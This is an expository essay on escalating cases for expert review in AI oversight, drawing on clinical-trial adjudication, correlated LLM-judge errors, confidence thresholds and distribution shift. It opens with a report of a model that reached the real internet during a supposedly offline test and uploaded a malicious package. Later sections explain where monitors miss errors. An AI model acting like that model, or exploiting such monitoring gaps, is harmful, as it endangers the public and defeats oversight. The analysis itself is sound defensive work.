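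A record from outside the transcript can reveal what the transcript does not show. In 2026, Anthropic tested several models on cyberattack exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs by the end of July.

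A reviewer who believed the same briefing as the model could have read such a transcript and taken it for an ordinary exercise. An alert for any outgoing connection from a test that was supposed to be offline would have shown immediately that something was wrong.

Anthropic has since added a similar check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model unexpectedly gaining internet access or aggressively trying to escape its test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Detecting internet access takes almost no judgement, because a network log can confirm it. Deciding whether a model is "aggressively" trying to escape does take judgement, so the classifier can miss it, as any first-tier reviewer can.

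Overseers can also count events. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This happens even if no single blocked action looks serious, so it may catch an agent that keeps trying different ways to do something it shouldn't.

Weaker signs are better suited to the second level of the GLASSY scheme. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. If the violation rate rose from 1% to 2%, experts would still have to read about 50 conversations to find each violation. A cheaper reviewer could read them first and pass the suspicious ones to the experts.

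In the 10,000-output example, suppose a set of triggers catches half of the 20 harmful outputs that the first tier missed and also fires on 1% of the 8,910 harmless outputs it closed. The experts then read 99 more cases and confirm nine or ten more harmful outputs, which is about ten readings for each one. Lowering the threshold found more harmful outputs but took 117 readings for each. An overseer could add the triggers first and then lower the threshold as far as the remaining expert time allows.

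Good triggers will be harder to find for harm done only through words. If a chatbot gradually persuades a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine, the conversation may contain no forbidden term or unusual action, and the patient may not complain because they are convinced.

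## Sending cases up when reviewers disagree

Two reviewers may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice was harmful even when the conversation contains nothing a trigger could catch. Their disagreement suggests that the case is hard, and an overseer can see that they disagree without knowing who is right. Clinical trials have long responded to disagreement with arbitration, which means having a further reviewer decide, as the Danish cardiologists did.

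### SENATOR's four stages

The SENATOR trial tested software that checks older hospital patients' prescriptions and suggests changes. Its main outcome was whether a patient had an adverse drug reaction, which can be hard to tell. An 80-year-old with several illnesses may become confused because of a new drug, an infection or the hospital stay itself. *The effect of SENATOR* (Lavan, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that adds reviewers as doubt about a case grows.

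The site investigator first rates the event as a certain, probable, possible, unlikely or indeterminate drug reaction. This investigator knows whether the patient's doctors received the software's advice, but the committee members who read the case afterwards don't.

| Stage | Which cases | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The site says "certain" or "unlikely", and a liaison officer at the trial's centre agrees | One blinded reviewer, who closes the case by agreeing with the site |
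| 2 | The site says "probable", "possible" or "indeterminate", or the stage 1 reviewer disagreed with it | Two blinded reviewers, working separately |
| 3 | The two reviewers differ substantially | A third blinded reviewer; the majority wins if all three think a reaction is at least possible |
| 4 | Anything still unsettled | The full committee, without the investigator from that site |

At stage 2, an agreement matrix gives the final verdict if the two ratings match or nearly match, and otherwise sends the case to the third reviewer. A split between "certain" and "probable" doesn't need a third reviewer, because both ratings count towards the main outcome. But a split between "probable" and "possible" affects whether the event counts at all.

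Sending up only the cases reviewers disagree on saves work on clear cases, but every reviewer relies on a form that the site's staff filled in, so one omission can mislead all of them.

The staff, who aren't blinded, could also bias the trial by choosing which events to report. SENATOR therefore requires them to report every case of 12 types of event, whatever they think caused it. These include falls, delirium, bleeding, kidney injury and low blood sugar with symptoms, and together the 12 types account for about 80% of the drug reactions that such patients develop in hospital. Monitors check that the sites comply. For the other 20% or so, the staff still decide what looks suspicious enough to report.

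The RESOLUTE All Comers trial of coronary stents used a stricter test of agreement. Vranckx, McFadden and colleagues explain in *Clinical event committees in coronary stent trials* that three reviewers read each event separately, and their verdict was final only if all three agreed. Otherwise the committee met, tried to reach a unanimous decision, and took a majority vote if it couldn't. It also recorded its reasons so that others could check whether meetings with different members decided similar cases the same way.

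### What a third reviewer adds

Suppose three reviewers each have a false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the majority will wrongly report an event in 2.8% of cases where none occurred. Exactly two reviewers are wrong in 2.7% of these cases (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), and all three are wrong in 0.1%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the majority is wrong in 10% of these cases, the same as a single reviewer.

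A trial can get the same 2.8% error rate by calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. That takes an average of 2.18 readings per case instead of three. But in 1% of cases the first two reviewers are wrong together and the third never sees the case, so even a perfect third reviewer could remove only the other 1.8 percentage points of error. Under the RESOLUTE rule, an error would escape discussion only if all three reviewers were wrong together, which happens in 0.1% of cases, but 27% of cases would need a meeting.

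Kahan and colleagues also simulated a trial of 1,000 patients in which the power (the chance of detecting a real benefit) would be 80% if every verdict were correct. They gave the reviewers false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%.

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Power with one reviewer | Power with three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| 0.90 | 39.6% | 39.7% |

Even at the lower correlation, going from five reviewers to seven added only 3.7 percentage points. Kahan and colleagues conclude that more than three reviewers will rarely be worth it, because published figures for agreement between reviewers are mostly above 0.50.

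In those figures, though, accurate reviewers agree largely because both are right. Two reviewers who each err independently 10% of the time would reach a kappa of 0.64 in a trial where half the patients have the event. Going from three such reviewers to five would cut the majority's error rate from 2.8% to 0.9%. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that extra reviewers are useless, because their value depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the others.

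### Fewer disagreements, more hidden errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers with error rates p1 and p2 are wrong together:

wrong together = p1 × p2 + correlation × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagree = p1 + p2 − 2 × wrong together

For two reviewers who each get 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, this gives:

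| Error correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagree, so the case goes to an arbiter | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Both right | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Both wrong, so nobody looks again | 10 | 55 | 100 |

When the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the arbiter has half as much work as when they are independent, but more than five times as many errors go unnoticed. An overseer who judged the system by the arbiter's workload would therefore prefer the worse pair of reviewers.

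A short queue can also mean that the reviewers are usually right. Two independent reviewers with error rates of about 4.7% would disagree on 90 cases too, but would both be wrong on only about two. To tell these situations apart, the overseer needs some cases with trusted answers, such as verdicts from experts who didn't see the reviewers' decisions.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without trusted answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true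 one.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked LLM judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the formula above, two judges with error rates of 8% and this correlation would both be wrong on about 48 cases in 1,000 and disagree on about 65. Sending up the disagreements would expose only about 40% of each judge's errors.

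More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Shared errors also distort grading when a model is the judge, because it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

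Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to models deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel that checked labels for online shopping.

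| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.39, adding judges could never provide more than about 2.6 effective votes. A panel can still outperform its best judge, as SynthAVE's panel of 21 did, but this doesn't always happen. Kohli's panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best judge (71.8%), and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models had the right answer.

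Effective votes are also only a summary. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of models can't show how often all the models fail at once, and disagreement won't expose those errors.

In Kohli's results, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 cases and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority was wrong on about 251 of the other 681 cases. Escalating every case without a unanimous verdict would therefore have sent experts about 90% of the panel's errors, but they would have had to read about two-thirds of all cases.

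People's errors are correlated too, but perhaps less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison probably favors the humans, because the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer, so a misconception most people share would not count as an error. In forecasting, where answers can be checked against real outcomes, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three LLMs and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

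### Choosing a second reviewer

A reviewer with a different design may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They had the models grade work against rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria, and checked the grades against human ones. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas 50.3% would be expected if their errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

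Rao and Callison-Burch call the two kinds of judge "wrong in the same places". Some of these shared errors may be on cases with no clear answer, since the human graders disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors. But the LLM judges also repeated errors on cases where the humans were unanimous. As a result, letting Jev decide the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to an LLM judge saved money but added little accuracy. The best such combination beat the best single judge by 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

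Using a second judge from another company doesn't help much either. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that share rose slightly. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

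Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. The frontier judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight judges, and adding five of the smaller judges to six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker judges made more errors. On the same test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. A weaker judge may therefore be more useful for raising doubts than for casting a deciding vote.

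Kahan and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for trials when nobody knows whether site doctors or central reviewers are more accurate. A panel of one site doctor and two central reviewers came first or second in each of the three situations they simulated.

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 outputs were harmful, and the first tier had a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Suppose the overseer adds a second automated reviewer with the same error rates and sends the experts any output that either reviewer flags.

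| | One reviewer | Two, independent errors | Two, error correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful outputs sent to experts | 80 | 96 | 88 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Harmless outputs sent to experts | 990 | 1,881 | 1,436 |
| Expert readings | 1,070 | 1,977 | 1,524 |

The correlated reviewer finds eight more harmful outputs instead of 16, but adds only half as many expert readings. In both cases, the experts read about 57 extra outputs for each additional harmful one that reaches them. The correlation therefore limits how many missed outputs a second reviewer can recover, but doesn't increase the expert time needed for each one.

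### Voting before talking

Reviewers can also settle a disagreement by discussing it. One cardiologist may point out an ECG change that another overlooked, and both may then reach the right verdict. But the group may follow one dominant member, which is why Seltzer and colleagues preferred separate votes. If two members of a three-person committee always defer to the third, the committee is wrong as often as that person. When each member is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Deferring raises that to 10%, or to 20% if the dominant member is wrong twice as often as the others.

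In simulations by Kahan and colleagues, discussion was worthwhile when it made individual reviewers more accurate, although a very large rise in the correlation between reviewers could cancel out a small gain in accuracy. They had no data on which effect is more common in real committees.

There is direct evidence that discussion among LLM judges removes disagreement without removing many errors. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven judges from seven companies whether computer programs were correct, then showed each judge the others' verdicts and parts of their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the discussion, at least one judge had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so a rule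 that escalated disagreements would have caught none of them.

The judges' arguments accounted for little of the rise in unanimity. In a separate matched set of 280 programs, showing the judges only one another's verdicts, without the reasoning, produced 91.5% of the rise. Asking each judge to look again without showing it anything from the others produced 79.6%. An overseer should therefore keep the first verdicts even if the judges never communicate. The round-by-round figures come from the 291 of 600 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. These programs were easier than average, so the effect on the hardest cases is less certain.

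*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three copies of a model with the same number of rounds in which each copy reconsidered alone. Debate increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For two of the models, debate was only about one point more accurate than a simple vote, and the gain for the third could have been chance. The models also gave more weight to a peer with a good stated track record than to one with professional credentials. That is sensible if the record is accurate and relevant, but it can also let one judge dominate.

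The RESOLUTE committee's procedure avoided much of this problem because members voted separately and met only to discuss the cases they disagreed on. Overseers of AI systems can likewise use the judges' first, separate verdicts to decide which cases to escalate. The arbiter should probably also read the case before reading any debate about it. Shu cites an experiment in which an LLM arbiter read the full record of each debate and could overturn the majority. When it did, it was right only 42.7% of the time.

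## Sending cases up when an AI reviewer is unsure

When a single AI reviewer reads each case, disagreement between reviewers can't trigger escalation, but the reviewer can attach a confidence score to its verdict. The overseer can then accept verdicts that score above a threshold and send the rest to experts. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026) summarises a January 2026 meeting whose participants concluded that people can't review every AI output at scale and listed this kind of triage as one solution. They also put AI that directly affects endpoint decisions in their highest risk class, which calls for rigorous validation.

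### Calibration and coverage

An AI reviewer's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its verdicts are right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. The expected-loss rule for escalation needs calibrated scores because it multiplies the probability of an error by the loss that error would cause.

Calibration alone doesn't help the overseer choose which cases to escalate. A reviewer that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to escalate one case before another. Suppose another reviewer is also right 80% of the time. It reports 99% confidence in half of its verdicts, of which 95% are right, and 95% confidence in the other half, of which only 65% are right. This reviewer is badly overconfident but more useful, because the overseer can escalate the second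 half after learning, from cases with known answers, how often verdicts at each confidence level are right.

Raising the confidence threshold usually makes the automatic verdicts more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of cases that the reviewer decides automatically. For example, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, an AI system tested on DELIVER, a heart failure trial, agreed with the human adjudicators on 83% of 1,597 potential events. Referring the uncertain events to people raised accuracy to 91% and still cut manual work by 84%. Badrouchi (2025), in *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication*, reported 96% agreement when the model was confident.

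The 96% probably comes from a stricter threshold. If people decided 16% of the events and their verdicts counted as correct, the AI must have matched the adjudicators on about 89% of the rest. It would have been right on only about half of the events it referred.

### Auto-MACE

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-MACE, a system the researchers built from two models. OpenAI's o1-mini reads the case and gives a verdict, following a prompt the researchers refined repeatedly. The second model, which they trained on events a committee had already judged, assigns the confidence level.

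They tested it on PARADISE-MI, a trial that compared the heart drugs sacubitril/valsartan and ramipril in 5,661 patients whose heart attack had weakened the heart or caused lung congestion. In the table below, the figures for cases where the AI was unsure follow from the other rows.

| | Deaths | Possible heart attacks | Possible strokes | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events | 455 | 659 | 167 | 1,281 |
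| Auto-MACE confident | 315 (69%) | 301 (46%) | 136 (81%) | 752 (59%) |
| Agreement with committee when confident | 97% | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| Agreement when unsure | 61% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Agreement on all events | 86% | 76% | 84% | 81% |

If the committee had read only the cases the AI was unsure about, it would not have read 752 of the events, and about 59 of those would have received a different verdict from the one the committee gave. The other 529 events contained about 190 of the 249 disagreements.

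At £80 per event, a typical price in the stroke trials, reviewing the unsure events would cost about £220 for each verdict the committee changed. For the confident events, it would cost about £1,020. Skipping the confident events would save less than £80 each, because part of that price pays for preparing a file that the AI needs too.

Auto-MACE was least often confident about heart attacks, which still account for more than half of the 59 differing verdicts. Badrouchi mentions that the system had trouble extracting troponin types and values, which the definition of a heart attack depends on. For strokes, leaving out the fifth of cases with low confidence raised agreement only from 84% to 88%.

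Auto-MACE's 86% on all deaths is a fairer figure than its 97% to compare with the Danish cardiologists, who disagreed with one another on roughly a fifth of deaths. The cardiologists read every death, while the 97% leaves out the 31% that were hardest for Auto-MACE. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of LLM judges, which can seem to outperform people on contested items because of how researchers select the items or calculate the human baseline. When the baselines were matched, the human raters did better overall on all three benchmarks.

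Auto-MACE's verdicts gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 (95% CI 0.78 to 1.07) for the two drugs, and the committee's gave 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05). The agreement is reassuring but not a hard test, because the effect was so small that errors equally common in both drug groups could hardly have shrunk it.

### ADAPT-CEC and its reference verdicts

In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm, ADAPT-CEC, on one trial, ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, and tested it on another, EUCLID. They adapted it to EUCLID with only 20 suspected events for each endpoint. A hybrid version used human adjudication for the 30% of suspected events where the algorithm was least certain.

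| | Endpoints classified correctly | Non-endpoints classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 76.3% | 99.8% |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| Hybrid | 95.6% | 99.6% |

"Correctly" here means in agreement with human adjudication. The human verdicts in the hybrid were probably also the reference, although Vemulapalli and colleagues don't say so explicitly. If they were, the hybrid would be scored correct on all of that 30%, whichever cases it contained.

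A better baseline is a hybrid in which people review a random 30% of cases. That would remove about 30% of the errors and raise the score for endpoints from 86.4% to about 90.5%. So of the nine points the actual hybrid gained, about four came from treating human verdicts as correct and about five from the algorithm selecting cases it was more likely to get wrong. For non-endpoints, the hybrid gained about as much as random selection would have.

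The hybrid also did less well on heart attacks than its 95.6% suggests, with an F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of real events that a reviewer finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. For example, a reviewer that found 80% of heart attacks and was right in 80% of the cases it called heart attacks would score 0.80.

The high scores for non-endpoints may also be inflated. Vemulapalli and colleagues report 13,885 suspected events, which is also the number of patients in EUCLID. If the percentages are based on patients rather than events, many of the correct "non-endpoints" may be people nobody suspected of having had an event.

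In EUCLID, the hazard ratio was 1.02 with human adjudication, 1.04 with the hybrid and 0.98 with ADAPT-CEC alone. The trial is an even weaker test of this than PARADISE-MI, because its two drugs performed almost equally.

### Automatic decisions in live use

Both systems reviewed events that people had already judged. Vemulapalli and colleagues call for prospective studies, in which the AI would run during a trial. No trial seems to have reported using AI confidence to decide which events its committee reads.

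The nearest precedent uses fixed rules. *A hybrid automated event adjudication system for clinical trials* (Yuan, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes software that confirms an event if the data on a site's report form match a preset definition, and otherwise leaves the decision to a human committee. In COMPASS, a trial of anti-clotting drugs, the software confirmed 1,652 of 3,283 main outcomes, including 59.7% of causes of death but only 21.1% of strokes. It cut human review from about 1,303 hours to 717, allowing for setup time. In a second trial, NAVIGATE ESUS, it confirmed 383 of 737 outcomes and cut review from 387 hours to 196.

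For these outcomes, the software could confirm an event but couldn't reject one by itself. It could therefore create false positives, but any real event it missed still went to the committee. An AI reviewer that can also close a case as "no event" needs stronger evidence of its accuracy.

The best evidence that an AI score can direct experts' time comes from breast cancer screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

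Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
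| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group.

The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The 12% reduction reported in AusDoc's headline, 82 cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance.

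Interval cancers are a much better check than a past verdict. A tumour that appears a year later counts as a miss no matter who read the mammogram, so the result doesn't depend on agreement with an earlier reader. A radiologist still read every image, though, so MASAI supports dropping the second expert on most cases but not letting the AI close cases alone. The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images.

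MASAI's scores measured risk, while Auto-MACE's measured confidence. In screening, the two probably lead to similar choices, because cancer is rare and an AI can be fairly sure about most low-risk images and unsure mainly about high-risk ones. But when about half of the suspected events are real, an AI reviewer can be very confident that a case is an event, and sending it up as "high risk" would waste an expert's time.

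### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Statisticians can set an LLM judge's threshold for sending cases up so that it guarantees a level of agreement with people. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) introduced a method for doing this with judges that pick the better of two answers.

The judge first needs a confidence score. The method simulates several annotators by asking the same model the question several times, each time after showing it a few examples of human choices. If the simulated annotators all strongly favour the same answer, confidence is high.

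People then judge a sample of cases, called the calibration set. The overseer chooses a target, such as disagreement with people on at most 10% of the cases the judge decides, and an acceptable risk of missing that target, written δ. Starting from a very strict threshold, the overseer counts the calibration cases above it (N) and the disagreements among them (Y), then calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be:

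upper bound = the largest rate r at which the chance of seeing Y or fewer disagreements in N cases is at least δ

If the bound is below the target, the overseer lowers the threshold a little and repeats the calculation. The overseer uses the last threshold that passes. Suppose people have judged 500 cases, and the target and δ are both 10%.

| Threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
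| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.80, the judge disagrees with people on 8% of the sample, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. The overseer therefore stops at 0.90, where the judge decides 40% of cases. With 5,000 labelled cases and the same rates, the upper bound on the disagreement rate at 0.80 would be about 8.7%, so the judge could decide 60% of cases.

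The fixed order matters because an overseer who tried dozens of thresholds and picked the one with the best result might pick one that had passed by luck.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses a related method with a smaller safety margin of B/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled cases and B is the largest loss that one case can cause. With 500 cases and a loss of 1 for each error, the margin is about 0.2 percentage points. But the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over the calibration sets the overseer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target.

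Neither guarantee helps much against rare harm if the target is overall agreement, because a judge can reach that target by calling everything harmless. The overseer needs a bound on the share of harmful outputs that the judge releases, so the calibration set must contain harmful outputs. The judge would have to catch 230 out of 230 to show with 90% confidence that it releases at most 1% of them. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, experts would have to read about 230,000 random outputs to find that many, which would take about 19,000 hours at five minutes each. Searching for harmful outputs in likely places would be faster, but those might be easier or harder for the judge to recognise than the ones it will meet in use.

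### Choosing among many answers

These thresholds work well only if the judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this pattern weakens when a judge picks the best of many answers, because it must spread its probability over all of them. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. For one judge choosing between summaries, this happened in 14% of threshold pairs when there were five candidates and 34% when there were 20. If confidence were unrelated to agreement, it would happen in about half.

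Their solution has two stages. In the first, they look at where the judge ranked the human favourite in each calibration case, and find a shortlist length that would include the favourite at least 90% of the time. In the second, they measure the gap between the judge's first choice and the runner-up on the shortlist, and set a threshold for that gap with the binomial bound described above. Writing α for the risk that the shortlist omits the favourite and ε for the permitted error within it, the combined guarantee is:

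agreement on the cases the judge decides ≥ (1 − ε) × (1 − α)

With both set at 10%, the judge should agree with people on at least 81% of the cases it decides.

Li and colleagues tested this on four datasets, splitting each at random into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. With ten candidates per question, GPT-OSS-120B, the largest judge, agreed with people on 54% to 60% of all cases. With the two-stage threshold, it decided 64% to 72% of cases and agreed with people on 88% to 90% of those. With a single-stage threshold that used the same type of score, it decided only 50% to 58% of cases.

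They also report that the two-stage method met the 81% target in more than 90% of splits for every judge, as it should with δ at 10%, while the single-stage method fell well short. But some of these figures can't be right. For the smallest judge on one dataset, single-stage agreement averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet supposedly exceeded 81% in 47.6% of splits. With that average and spread, it could exceed 81% in at most about 13% of splits. The claim that only the two-stage method meets its guarantee depends on these success rates, but the gain in coverage doesn't.

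A case that the judge can't decide need not go straight to a person. *Trust or Escalate* also proposed a cascade, in which a cheap model tries first and passes unsure cases to a stronger one. In one of Li and colleagues' cascades, three models of increasing size together decided 81% of cases, compared with 70% for the strongest model alone. The strongest model gave 29% of those verdicts. It also had to read the 19% of cases that no model could decide, so it read about 42% of all cases. That is still a saving, but a smaller one than if it had read only 29% of cases.

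The combined guarantee requires that people have a single favourite among the answers and that the shortlist not become less reliable as the judge becomes more confident. Li and colleagues' tests support the second assumption but don't prove it. The calibration cases and the new cases must also be exchangeable, which means, roughly, that they come from the same source and that only chance determined which ones people labelled.

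Even then, the guarantee is only for agreement with people, who can be wrong.

### Confident errors

A reviewer that is wrong and confident will close the case, so confidence-based escalation can't catch the error. *SCOPE* (2026) gives the example of position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in a comparison. This bias can make a reviewer highly confident in the wrong answer, even if its scores look well calibrated on average.

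Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts at 95% confidence and 950 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If 40 of the 50 errors are among 100 cases where the worse answer came first, the judge is wrong on 40% of those cases and about 1% of the others. An overseer who knows about this bias can ask the judge twice, reverse the order of the answers the second time, and escalate the case if the verdict changes. Biases that nobody has identified yet are harder to test for.

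Good reasoning is not a reliable sign of a correct verdict either. In *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 decided whether deaths in trials run by the drug company Eli Lilly were cardiovascular, and was right 68% of the time. Another language model then graded GPT-4's written reasoning for 100 patients and found it logically consistent in 98% of cases and faithful to the committee's guidelines in 96%. At those rates, at least 30 of the 32 wrong verdicts in every 100 would have come with logically consistent reasoning. The reasoning scored much lower on getting dates and time frames right (31%), so scoring specific facts might be more useful than scoring logical consistency.

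Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4, but they aren't necessarily less confident when they are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges mostly repeat such confident errors. Triggers can catch some of them, but catching the rest requires someone to check verdicts that nobody doubted. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* has the committee confirm at least 10% of the automatic decisions.

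### When the cases change

A threshold can stop working when the mix of cases changes, even if the threshold and the judge stay the same. Suppose 90% of the cases a judge decides are routine questions, on which it disagrees with people 4% of the time, and 10% are about drug interactions, on which it disagrees 24% of the time. The overall disagreement rate is 6%, below a 10% target. If a hospital starts using the chatbot and drug interactions become half of the cases the judge decides, the rate rises to 14%.

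Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "may become less tight" when new cases differ from the calibration set. This understates the problem, because in this example the guarantee fails. Their experiments couldn't reveal such a failure, since both halves of each split came from the same dataset.

The cases can change when new users arrive or when the AI system under review is updated. In clinical trials, Badrouchi warns that a system may read handwritten, scanned or translated records less well than the files researchers tested it on. The AI judge can also change if its developer replaces the model behind it. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested a specialised model on 1,046 descriptions of follow-up calls in a Chinese heart trial and found that it held up better over time than different versions of GPT-4.

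In a cascade, the second judge sees only the cases the first found difficult, so the overseer should set the second judge's threshold using cases of that kind. A random sample would include many easy cases that the second judge will never receive.

Adapting a reviewer to new cases can take much less data than guaranteeing its accuracy on them. Vemulapalli and colleagues adapted ADAPT-CEC with 20 events per endpoint. Even if a reviewer got 20 out of 20 new cases right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, by the same 90% bound.

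An overseer can detect some changes in the cases without new labels. If a judge that normally escalates 30% of cases starts escalating 45%, the cases have probably changed. A steady rate doesn't rule out a problem, because the judge may be just as confident about the new cases but wrong more often. The experts' verdicts on escalated cases won't reveal these errors, because those cases all fell below the confidence threshold. To reset the threshold, the overseer needs new human verdicts on a random sample that includes cases the judge was sure about.

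## Checking the cases that experts did not see

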